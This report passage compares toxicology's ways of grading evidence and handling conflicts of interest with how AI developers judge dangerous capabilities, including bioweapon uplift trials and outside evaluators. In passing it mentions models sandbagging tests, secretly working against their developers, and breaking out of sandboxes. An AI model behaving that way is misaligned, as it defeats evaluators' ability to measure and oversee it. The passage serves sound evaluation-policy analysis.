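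These are good reasons not to publish a single figure, but they don't rule out publishing a range. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model lacks an ability. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise this to 55%, and a ratio of 3 to 75%. Both ratios could be called "weak", yet they might lead to different decisions. The reviewers found the exercise useful for making them examine the evidence, but not for the ratings it produced.

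They had a more basic objection to relying on behavioural tests alone. They wrote that other industries typically require a system that could cause severe harm to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule above, showing this through testing would take about three billion independent attempts without a failure. No developer can do that, so a negative finding about severe harm also needs other evidence, such as evidence of how the system works or how well the company controls changes to it.

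The safety case also covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions for when it would stop applying. They noted that a developer is trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, which are among the abilities the models must lack for the argument to hold.

### What a negative finding has to specify

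IARC's limits on negative evidence and the reviewers' advice to developers have much in common. Together with the arithmetic, they suggest that a defensible negative finding should specify:

- the version of the model, its tools and memory, and who will use it for what
- the tasks, time and resources that the tests covered
- the number of independent attempts, and the highest success rate that the results still allow
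- how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance (called *elicitation*), and why they think it wasn't sandbagging
- how likely the tests were to detect the ability if the model had it
- the date or the changes to the model that would end the finding, and the evidence that would overturn it.

Developers could easily overlook how likely their tests are to detect a dangerous capability. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019) explain in *The IARC Monographs* that IARC's experts now have to consider whether a study was *informative*, meaning likely to detect a real effect. A study of cancer in workers is uninformative if it ends before tumours have had time to develop, however carefully the researchers ran it.

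Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a test detects the ability in 90% of models that have it and never gives a false alarm, a negative result lowers the probability to 9%. If the test detects only 30% of them, the probability falls only to 41%. Toxicologists check their short-term tests by including a substance that should give a positive result. Evaluators could do the same with a person or a model that they know has the ability, though passing this check wouldn't show that the test can detect the ability in a model that is sandbagging.

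A developer could then report, for example, that a model with certain tools failed all 300 independent attempts at a representative set of tasks, so its success rate on such tasks is probably below 1%. If the developer had also set a limit beforehand on the success rate it would accept, it could use "cannot rule out", OpenAI's phrase for Astra, to mean that the upper bound on the model's success rate was above that limit. Without a stated limit, the phrase is true of every model, because no number of failures brings the upper bound to zero.

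## What happens when the party being judged produces the evidence?

A developer's report of 300 failed attempts at a dangerous task is weak evidence unless readers can trust that the developer tried hard and counted every attempt. But the developer has a conflict of interest because it hopes to sell the model. Chemical companies have had the same conflict for decades, and toxicology deals with it in two ways. Regulators let companies supply the evidence but control how laboratories produce it. IARC uses studies that anyone can read, and keeps people with a stake in the outcome off the panels that grade the studies.

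### Company studies under inspection

A company that wants to sell a pesticide has to pay for most of the safety studies, which would otherwise cost taxpayers a great deal. Official guidelines set much of the studies' design, and the laboratory has to follow good laboratory practice, the rules on planning and record-keeping that earn a study the top Klimisch score.

The rules on good laboratory practice came out of a fraud. In the 1970s US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory near Chicago that tested many of the country's drugs and pesticides, had invented results. A jury convicted three of its former managers in 1983. By then the US Food and Drug Administration and the OECD had both issued rules. These require a laboratory to write a plan before it starts, keep the raw data and tissue samples, and have a separate unit check the work. Government inspectors can then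 compare the report with the archive.

This makes it hard to invent data. It also lets regulators redo the statistics, because it gives them the results for each animal, which academic papers seldom include.

A company can choose which studies to submit, even if all of them could pass an inspection. Suppose a chemical is harmful and a good study has a 70% chance of detecting the harm. A company that runs one study will get a clean result 30% of the time. If it runs three, the chance of getting at least one clean result is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and it can submit only a clean study.

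US and EU law makes it harder for companies to withhold evidence of harm. US pesticide makers have to tell the EPA about evidence of harmful effects even after the agency has approved the product. Since 2021, companies seeking EU approval have had to notify EFSA of their studies before starting them, so officials can ask about any they don't submit. But the company still picks the laboratory, pays it and writes the first interpretation of the results.

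### Published studies and independent experts

IARC asks prospective panel members to declare their employment, consulting work, research funding and other financial interests. Before the meeting, it publishes the names of those attending, which lets outsiders point out interests a member didn't declare. Companies may send observers, but the observers can't draft text or help grade the evidence.

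Critics can read the same studies as the panel, which is the great advantage of this arrangement. Its main weakness is that much of the relevant evidence may be in company files, as it was for glyphosate. IARC then has to rely on what scientists chose to publish.

Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist who has consulted for Monsanto and its present owner, Bayer, thinks academics have a conflict of interest too. In an interview with Undark, *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), he argues that a researcher who runs a large study and finds nothing will struggle to publish papers and win grants. He has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it describes ordinary publication bias. IARC's rules on financial interests can't remove this bias, because it affects the studies before any panel member reads them.

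### How much sponsorship changes the results

The best measurements come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. In the first three rows of the table, a ratio above 1 means that sponsored studies favoured the product more often.

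| Comparison | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on benefits | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not given |

If half of unsponsored studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also more likely to reach conclusions that didn't match their results, so a reader who reads only the conclusions is especially likely to be misled.

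The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of randomisation and selective reporting, and better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that standard quality tools don't detect. A company can introduce this bias without breaking any rule, for example through an unfair comparison like the one in the antipsychotic trials.

But bias may not explain the whole difference. Companies also tend to pay for large trials of products they have good reason to think will work, and those trials should succeed more often.

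The row on harms is the closest to toxicology. The review's summary calls the harms results "similar", but the interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so sponsorship could matter a lot or not at all. We have no good reason to assume that the 1.27 figure applies to pesticides. A sensible assessor would give somewhat less weight to a company's reassuring study, and would take it very seriously when a company reports that its own product did harm.

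### The retracted glyphosate review

In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro reviewed the safety of glyphosate and Roundup in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under expected conditions of use. They thanked Monsanto's scientists for their help but listed none of them as an author.

In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who study how companies influence science, ranked the review in the top 0.1% of papers on glyphosate by citations. They found that public health agencies and Wikipedia had cited it, usually without mentioning Monsanto's part in it.

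Evidence of that part emerged in 2017, when people suing Monsanto over their cancers obtained its internal emails. KQED's *Emails reveal Monsanto's tactics to defend glyphosate against cancer fears* describes one in which William Heydens, a Monsanto executive, suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it, so that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

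The journal took no action on the glyphosate review for eight years after evidence of ghostwriting by Monsanto emerged in court. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's editors, first received a complaint in July 2025, from Kaurov and Oreskes, and retracted the review that November. His main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write it without credit. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed.

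Bayer says the acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's involvement. Williams, the only surviving author, didn't reply to the journal. His medical college had looked into the matter in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, an editorial with 66 signatories, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. They argued that van den Berg identified no scientific error. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company couldn't have supplied them, and later reviewers who saw them reached the same conclusion. EFSA had also said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

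The point about the missing studies is a good one, but the later reviews are weaker support than they seem. One is a 2015 paper by Helmut Greim and colleagues, including a Monsanto employee who was openly listed as an author. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher is now examining that paper too, after a complaint about ghostwriting. Its authors deny the charge. Greim and the current editor-in-chief of the journal that published his paper both signed the editorial. Ten signatories disclosed recent ties connected with glyphosate.

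EFSA's argument is stronger because its experts read the original studies. A review contains no new experiments, so a regulator who has the original studies can ignore it, but other readers usually can't. Health New Zealand cited the 2000 review in guidance for public health officers as late as 2024, according to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. Such readers want an independent judgement of the evidence, and if Heydens' email is accurate, they got Monsanto's judgement instead. That would justify the retraction even if every sentence in the review were true, but it wouldn't show that glyphosate causes cancer.

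### The case against IARC

IARC's critics say its experts have interests too. Legal Newsline reports that Christopher Portier, who attended the 2015 glyphosate meeting, soon became a $450-an-hour expert for people suing Monsanto. Portier was an invited specialist at the meeting, not the panel's non-voting chair as Legal Newsline calls him, so he took no part in grading the evidence. Charles Jameson, a full member of the panel, also later became an expert witness for the plaintiffs.

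The complaint is reasonable even if neither man did anything wrong. A declaration made before a meeting can't include a contract signed after it, but an expert might guess that one verdict will lead to more paid work than another. IARC could reduce the problem by asking members not to accept paid work on an agent for a few years after they evaluate it.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, objects more to IARC's secrecy. It points out that the deliberations are confidential, that nobody can see the drafts or how members voted, and that the reports get no public peer review.

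On 8 June 2026 the US State Department and Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) attacked IARC in HHS's *Joint statement on preeminence of US government regulating health risks for Americans*. They accused it of "advancing politicized narratives" that lawyers cite in American courts, and of blurring the distinction between hazard and risk. Their only example was red meat, and they named no expert with a conflict of interest. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had been on the legal team that won a $289 million verdict against Monsanto in 2018, which courts later reduced. The statement matters as a sign of IARC's political position, but it adds no evidence about whether its panels are biased.

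A month earlier, IARC had defended its independence in *Built Together, Sustained Together* (2026), telling its member states that its assessments give them "a shared and credible basis for action" when policy is contested. It had answered its critics in more detail in 2018, after an earlier round of attacks over glyphosate. It said then that its panels were free of vested interests and that it kept drafts confidential so that scientists could debate without outside pressure. Monsanto's observer had told the company that the 2015 meeting followed IARC's guidelines.

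That is a decent answer to the charge that the panel was rigged. It is less convincing on secrecy, because IARC could protect members during the meeting and still require the summary of disagreements, which is now optional.

### AI developers as their own examiners

AI developers usually design the tests of their own models, run them, and decide what the results mean. This gives them more control over the evidence than a pesticide company, which has to follow official test guidelines and send its results to a regulator. Their interest in the result is also less predictable, because a finding of dangerous capability can delay a release but also advertises how powerful the model is.

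IARC's approach would not work well for judging dangerous AI capabilities, because the most informative tests use a version of the model without safeguards, and outsiders can run those only if the developer lets them. Realistically, outsiders can either trust the developer's account or find ways to check it.

A standard for what the account must contain is one such way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew one up for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. (Several of its authors work for METR or for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.)

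| Part of the report | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | What danger the test relates to, and which results would rule the capability in or out |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, an example, and how graders marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how testers drew out its best performance |
| Results | Average or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
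| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would overturn it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

These items would expose some common problems, such as a developer making a model look safer by reporting only its scores with the safeguards on, or changing a public benchmark without explaining how. OpenAI's first announcement that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra would have failed almost every item, although STREAM doesn't yet cover cybersecurity.

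Where details could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and publish a statement from it. They also stress that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could fill in every item for a useless test. Good laboratory practice has the same limitation, but its inspectors can check whether the report is true.

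### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4 was closer to an inspection. METR read material that Anthropic had removed from the public version and could question the company's staff, so it could judge whether the removals hid anything important. But METR was still largely reviewing Anthropic's own account. Like the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, it could find gaps in the argument more easily than facts the developer had left out.

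*Embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff, should be better placed to find those facts. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring some in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. At the end of that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided.

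Six METR employees now have offices, computers and internal access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to those publicly without revealing what was redacted.

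Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but it is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. IARC would almost certainly bar an expert with such a relationship from grading the evidence. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such arrangements.

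### OpenAI's agreements

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

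On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will get selected models, training data and monitoring records, and will publish two reports.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get only the access required for each assessment rather than an employee's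 general access.

That difference matters for finding omissions, because an evaluator who has to request each file needs to know that it exists. So far, though, both companies have mainly produced agreements, and none of the embedded teams seems to have published findings.

### Which safeguards have a counterpart

| Safeguard in toxicology | Closest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Official guidelines for running each kind of test | None; each developer chooses its own methods |
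| Rules on what a report must contain | STREAM, which is voluntary |
| Inspectors who can compare the report with the raw data | Embedded evaluators, whom the company chooses and invites |
| A duty to notify studies before they start | None; STREAM only asks whether developers registered in advance what would overturn their conclusions |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for the people who judge | Anthropic's conditions for its evaluators |
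| A public body that reaches its own conclusion | None; government institutes test some models, but the developer makes the determination |
| Courts that can annul an official conclusion | None, because there is no official conclusion to annul |

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR's team could discover that a risk report left out an important test, perhaps more easily than a pesticide inspector, who usually sees only the studies a company has declared. But METR can do this only while Anthropic lets it stay, and Anthropic would still decide what the missing result meant.

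## What would a capability determination look like under these rules?

Anyone who disagrees with Anthropic's reading of the evidence needs another way to reach a conclusion. To show how GRADE and IARC's table would work for AI, this section applies them to one question: does access to a current frontier model materially help people towards a non-novel biological weapon, meaning one based on a known agent? The exercise was devised for this report and has no official standing. It relies on public evidence and covers the studies' findings, not their laboratory methods.

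### Stating the claim

| Part of the question | Choice made here |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults with some scientific education, little laboratory experience and no expert helping them |
| Intervention | A frontier model of late 2026 without safeguards, plus the internet |
| Comparison | The internet without any language model |
| Outcome | Completing the technical work needed to make a known agent |
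| Effect that would matter | At least twice as many people succeed |

Anthropic tracks almost the same question under the name CB-1, which covers chemical as well as biological weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

The words "without safeguards" make this a question about hazard. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and routes them to an older model, so a trial of Fable would mostly measure how well the blocking works.

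The comparison is also open to dispute. Older models that anyone can download will still be available whatever a developer decides about its new one, so a critic could reasonably argue that the comparison group should have access to them. That would make the new model's effect look smaller.

Doubling is an arbitrary threshold. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that experts haven't agreed on how much help to a novice is meaningful. But doubling is close to the effect they designed their trial to detect, which they chose before they had any results.

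### The randomised trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. All of them could search the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

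The main outcome was success in all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models achieved this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to the models. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A gap that large in the models' favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

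Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If success at each of three independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would become almost 2.9 times as likely. The same model gave only 1.32 for the three central tasks together (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

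### Rating the trial

Because the trial is randomised, its GRADE rating starts at high.

| GRADE domain | What matters in this trial | Levels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the people judging the samples didn't know who had used AI | 0 |
| Inconsistency | No other trial measured the same outcome | 0 |
| Indirectness | A harmless stand-in for the real task, and models from mid-2025 | 2 |
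| Imprecision | Nine successes in total | 2 |
| Publication bias | The researchers registered the trial in advance and published a disappointing result | 0 |

This brings the rating to very low, the bottom of the scale.

*Risk of bias.* Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but instruments measured most of the results. Twenty-five people, 13 with models and 12 without, left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures in the main analysis. The researchers also lowered the standard for success in one task after the trial, while still blinded to group assignment. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include the developers of the models in the trial. It commented on the design but had no authority over it. Medical reviewers have found that sponsorship can bias results in ways that standard checks miss, so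 a stricter reviewer might deduct a level, but the blinding makes that seem unnecessary.

*Imprecision.* Without AI, about 66 people in 1,000 would succeed. The measured ratio of 0.79 means 14 fewer would succeed with AI, but its interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, runs from 50 fewer to 107 more. The trial is compatible with AI either doubling the success rate, which would mean 66 more successes, or cutting it by three-quarters.

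Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, a trial would need about 640 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

The pooled estimates are more precise. Their intervals include a doubling but not a large reduction, so a reviewer who preferred them would take off one level instead of two, and the rating would still be very low. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AI at least doubled success is about 13% for a typical task and about 7% for the three central tasks together. (The same curves reproduce the researchers' own figures for the chance of any benefit, 85.5% and 77.8%, to within a percentage point.)

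*Indirectness.* The rating drops one level because the outcome is indirect. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, so their study can't show whether a model helps with the parts they left out.

The other level is for the age of the models, which probably makes the trial's estimate too low. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports Anthropic's view that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, could not meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. People may also be getting better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never showed them a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube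 as their most helpful resource.

Under GRADE, two trials can both lose a level for indirectness even though one probably overstates the effect and the other understates it. GRADE has no standard symbol for this difference in direction. Because AI changes so quickly, reviewers should write the direction next to the rating.

No later randomised trial of laboratory work seems to have been published, so the best study of the question is more than a year older than the models it is now needed to assess.

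### What the other evidence adds

A second uplift study, which appeared in the same month, had a very different result. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried.

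The two results don't conflict, because getting an answer right is a different outcome from getting an experiment to work. For the question here, accuracy on computer-based tasks is only a surrogate outcome. Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than novices using them did, so the novices weren't getting all the knowledge the models contained.

*Benchmarks*, which test the model itself, show the same thing. Hong and colleagues cite several on which leading models outperform experts, and they chose the models for their trial partly on such scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes one of these benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, among its CB-1 evaluations.

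Developers do most of the *expert red-teaming* themselves and publish little of it in detail. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records the company's finding that the model could give "specific, actionable information" that might save even experts time.

Anthropic's November results for Mythos 5.2 concern CB-2, but they help to show how far such tests can be relied on. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main ones in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams worked on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

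Nobody did the same work without the model, so these figures depend on people's guesses about how it would have gone otherwise. GRADE's exception for studies with no comparison group would apply only if the work were almost impossible without the model, which is in effect what the participants said. They may be right, but this is only their opinion, and opinions about AI's usefulness can change. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Having a few teams attempt the scenarios without AI would be a better test.

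Real misuse also provides some evidence. Anthropic reported in September that it had banned scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five such cases. Anthropic called them "evidence of capability" but said it couldn't show that anyone would use that capability for a weapon, or that the scientists meant harm. The scientists were trained researchers, so the cases are poor evidence of what novices could do.

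### Combining the streams by table

To use IARC's table, we have to match each kind of AI evidence to a kind of cancer evidence. Suppose uplift trials count as human studies, expert red-teaming as animal studies, and benchmarks as mechanistic studies. Uplift trials match human studies because the claim is about what people achieve.

The uplift evidence then fits IARC's definition of *limited*, because it is credible that AI helps novices in the laboratory, but chance could explain the difference. The red-teaming evidence is less than sufficient because it had no comparison group. The benchmark evidence, if it counts, is *strong* because models do well on several tests of relevant knowledge. Limited human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence put the model in Group 2A, meaning that it "probably" gives material help.

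But if benchmarks don't count as mechanistic evidence, the classification drops to "possibly". The grade for the uplift trials matters just as much, since someone could call them inadequate because their main outcome showed no benefit.

| Grade for the uplift trials | Benchmarks count as strong mechanistic evidence | Benchmarks don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Probably | Possibly |
| Inadequate | Possibly | Not classifiable |

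The same few studies can thus lead to three of IARC's four categories, and nobody has to make a mistake for that to happen. (Treating the uplift trials as animal studies, on the ground that nobody in them makes a real weapon, has the same effect as calling them inadequate.)

I don't think benchmarks should count as strong evidence here. IARC's key characteristics came from known carcinogens, but there is no list of AI models known to have helped someone make a weapon, so nobody can check which skills such models have in common. In the evidence we have, from Hong and from Zhang, a model's knowledge often fails to reach the person using it. That supports grading the benchmarks "limited" and concluding "possibly".

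Better red-teaming would make this argument unnecessary. If the red-teaming evidence were sufficient, it and limited evidence from trials would together lead to a classification of "probably", however the benchmarks were judged.

### Combining them by judgement

A narrative like the EPA's can cover what is missing from the table, mainly the age of the trial and the likely direction of its error. It might read: "Without safeguards, a frontier model of late 2026 may at least double the number of people with some scientific education who can make a known biological agent. The only trial of laboratory work didn't find such an effect, but it was too small to rule one out and used much weaker models. Later tests suggest that newer models give more help, though none shows that novices can use it."

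At very low certainty, reviewers using GRADE would write only that they are very uncertain whether the model has this effect. The stronger wording, "may", rests on the benchmarks and the red-teaming, so a reader who gives those no weight should reject it.

EFSA's experts would also want a probability. The trial gives a starting probability of 7% to 13% for a doubling. Everything learned since then about newer models might be 2 to 10 times as likely if they do give that much help as if they don't, which would put the probability between 14% and 60%. These ratios are guesses, and the wide range reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows.

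Even so, the range is narrow enough to settle what to do, at least for someone who thinks missing a real hazard would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. By Heather Douglas's reasoning, that person should act if the probability of a hazard is above 10%. The trial alone puts the probability near that threshold, and a modest allowance for newer models is enough to justify safeguards, whether the classification uses "possibly" or "probably".

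False alarms do cause harm, because blocking biology questions obstructs vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers. Developers can reduce that harm. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing, with safeguards it considers equally robust. A developer needs less evidence before it acts if a false alarm would do less harm.

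### Anthropic's determinations

Anthropic has taken the precautionary side of this argument since May 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several benchmarks. On that evidence, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave significant help, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit to novices from a group of models that included Opus 4. Their trial couldn't have ruled out significant help either, so it doesn't make the earlier decision a mistake.

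By 2026 the wording was firmer. The notes on Mythos Preview state that it likely crossed the CB-1 threshold. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. Anthropic's Transparency Hub uses the same wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which got the same protections as Opus 5.

When a company "treats" a model as having a capability, it is deciding how to act, and that decision doesn't show whether it thinks the evidence is strong or merely prefers to be safe. The exercise above leads to the same safeguards, but it also makes clear that the direct evidence is very weak, which someone deciding whether to pay for a larger trial would need to know.

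CB-2 is a different kind of judgement, because Anthropic is claiming that a capability is absent. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that most of it came from people testing the model. The case for absence depended on the model's failures to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas and give well-calibrated technical advice.

The November results for Mythos 5.2 fit that description. No report from the expert teams scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model. This is reasonable evidence that the model can't yet replace a leading specialist. But it comes from a small exercise, and even 16 independent failures would be consistent with a success rate of 17%. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so some of their failures may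 be weak evidence of what it could do with better tools.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complains that the company didn't say what score would have changed it. McCaslin and colleagues ask for this in their reporting standard. Without a stated score, the company can conclude that each model's slight improvement over the last wasn't quite enough.

The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to cover help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it more neutrally as an updated threshold.

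On a plain reading, the new test is harder to meet, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best member. In June, soon after the change, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it fell short of CB-2. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend under the old wording. There may have been good reasons for the change, because "help" is vague and nearly every useful tool gives some. But GRADE advises fixing the threshold before looking at the results, in order to prevent doubts about why a threshold was changed.

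### Two scales

Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 uses one phrase to express both the level of a capability and the strength of the evidence. Anthropic called the model's help to would-be weapon makers "limited" and added in brackets that it was uncertain about part of this judgement. It was describing the size of the effect, whereas IARC uses "limited" to grade evidence. A reader who knows both systems could take the sentence to mean either that the help is small or that the evidence for it is weak.

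A determination should rate how much help a model gives separately from how strong the evidence is. If there is weak evidence that a model gives a lot of help, the developer should add safeguards for now and run a better study. Another study would be a waste of money if there is already strong evidence that the model gives only a little. A single scale puts both models somewhere in the middle, so it doesn't show which response is needed.

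It can also make a model look more dangerous when only the evidence has improved. A second trial, with 640 people, of the models that Hong and colleagues used might raise the certainty from very low to moderate, even though the models would be no more capable.

For example, one condition of Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is that using the model doubles the company's rate of AI progress. Anthropic said it believed that Mythos 5.2 did not do this. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 repeated calculations came to 2 or more. The estimate was for a newer internal model, so it is indirect evidence about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic couldn't rule out a doubling and should have treated the threshold as reached.

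Most of this dispute disappears when two scales are used. The best estimate is below 2 and the interval includes 2, so under GRADE the acceleration is *likely* less than a doubling, with moderate certainty at best. Mowshowitz and Anthropic could both accept that sentence. They would still disagree about whether "likely less" is good enough for a threshold of this kind, which depends on the consequences of being wrong.

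The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned share sale to say that it had in fact met this threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Its policy allows this, since the threshold applies to progress that the company observes *or expects*. But a forecast about the next model is a third kind of statement, and it needs its own confidence rating.

### AgentStripes

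A few proposals for AI do grade the evidence separately. The most explicit is *AgentStripes* (2026), by Naik, Poudel and colleagues, most of whom work at Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru. It assesses whether an AI agent's makers have built it to be reliable and safe. An assessor rates 40 features, such as a limit on how long the agent can run or a requirement for approval of important actions, from 0 to 3. For each feature, the assessor also grades the evidence on a scale from written documentation to independent testing.

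Fixed rules turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 stripes. An agent can earn the first two stripes through documents and code, but it can earn more only if its safety features work in actual runs.

The idea is older than AI agents. Naik and colleagues cite the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, which has seven grades for how rigorously a laboratory examined a product. The grades don't depend on what the product is claimed to do.

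AgentStripes was tested on 30 publicly available agents using only code and documentation, so none could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 got no level because the language models acting as judges hadn't seen the files they needed. AgentStripes usefully separates "we looked and found little" from "we couldn't tell", like the EPA but unlike IARC, whose Group 3 combines them.

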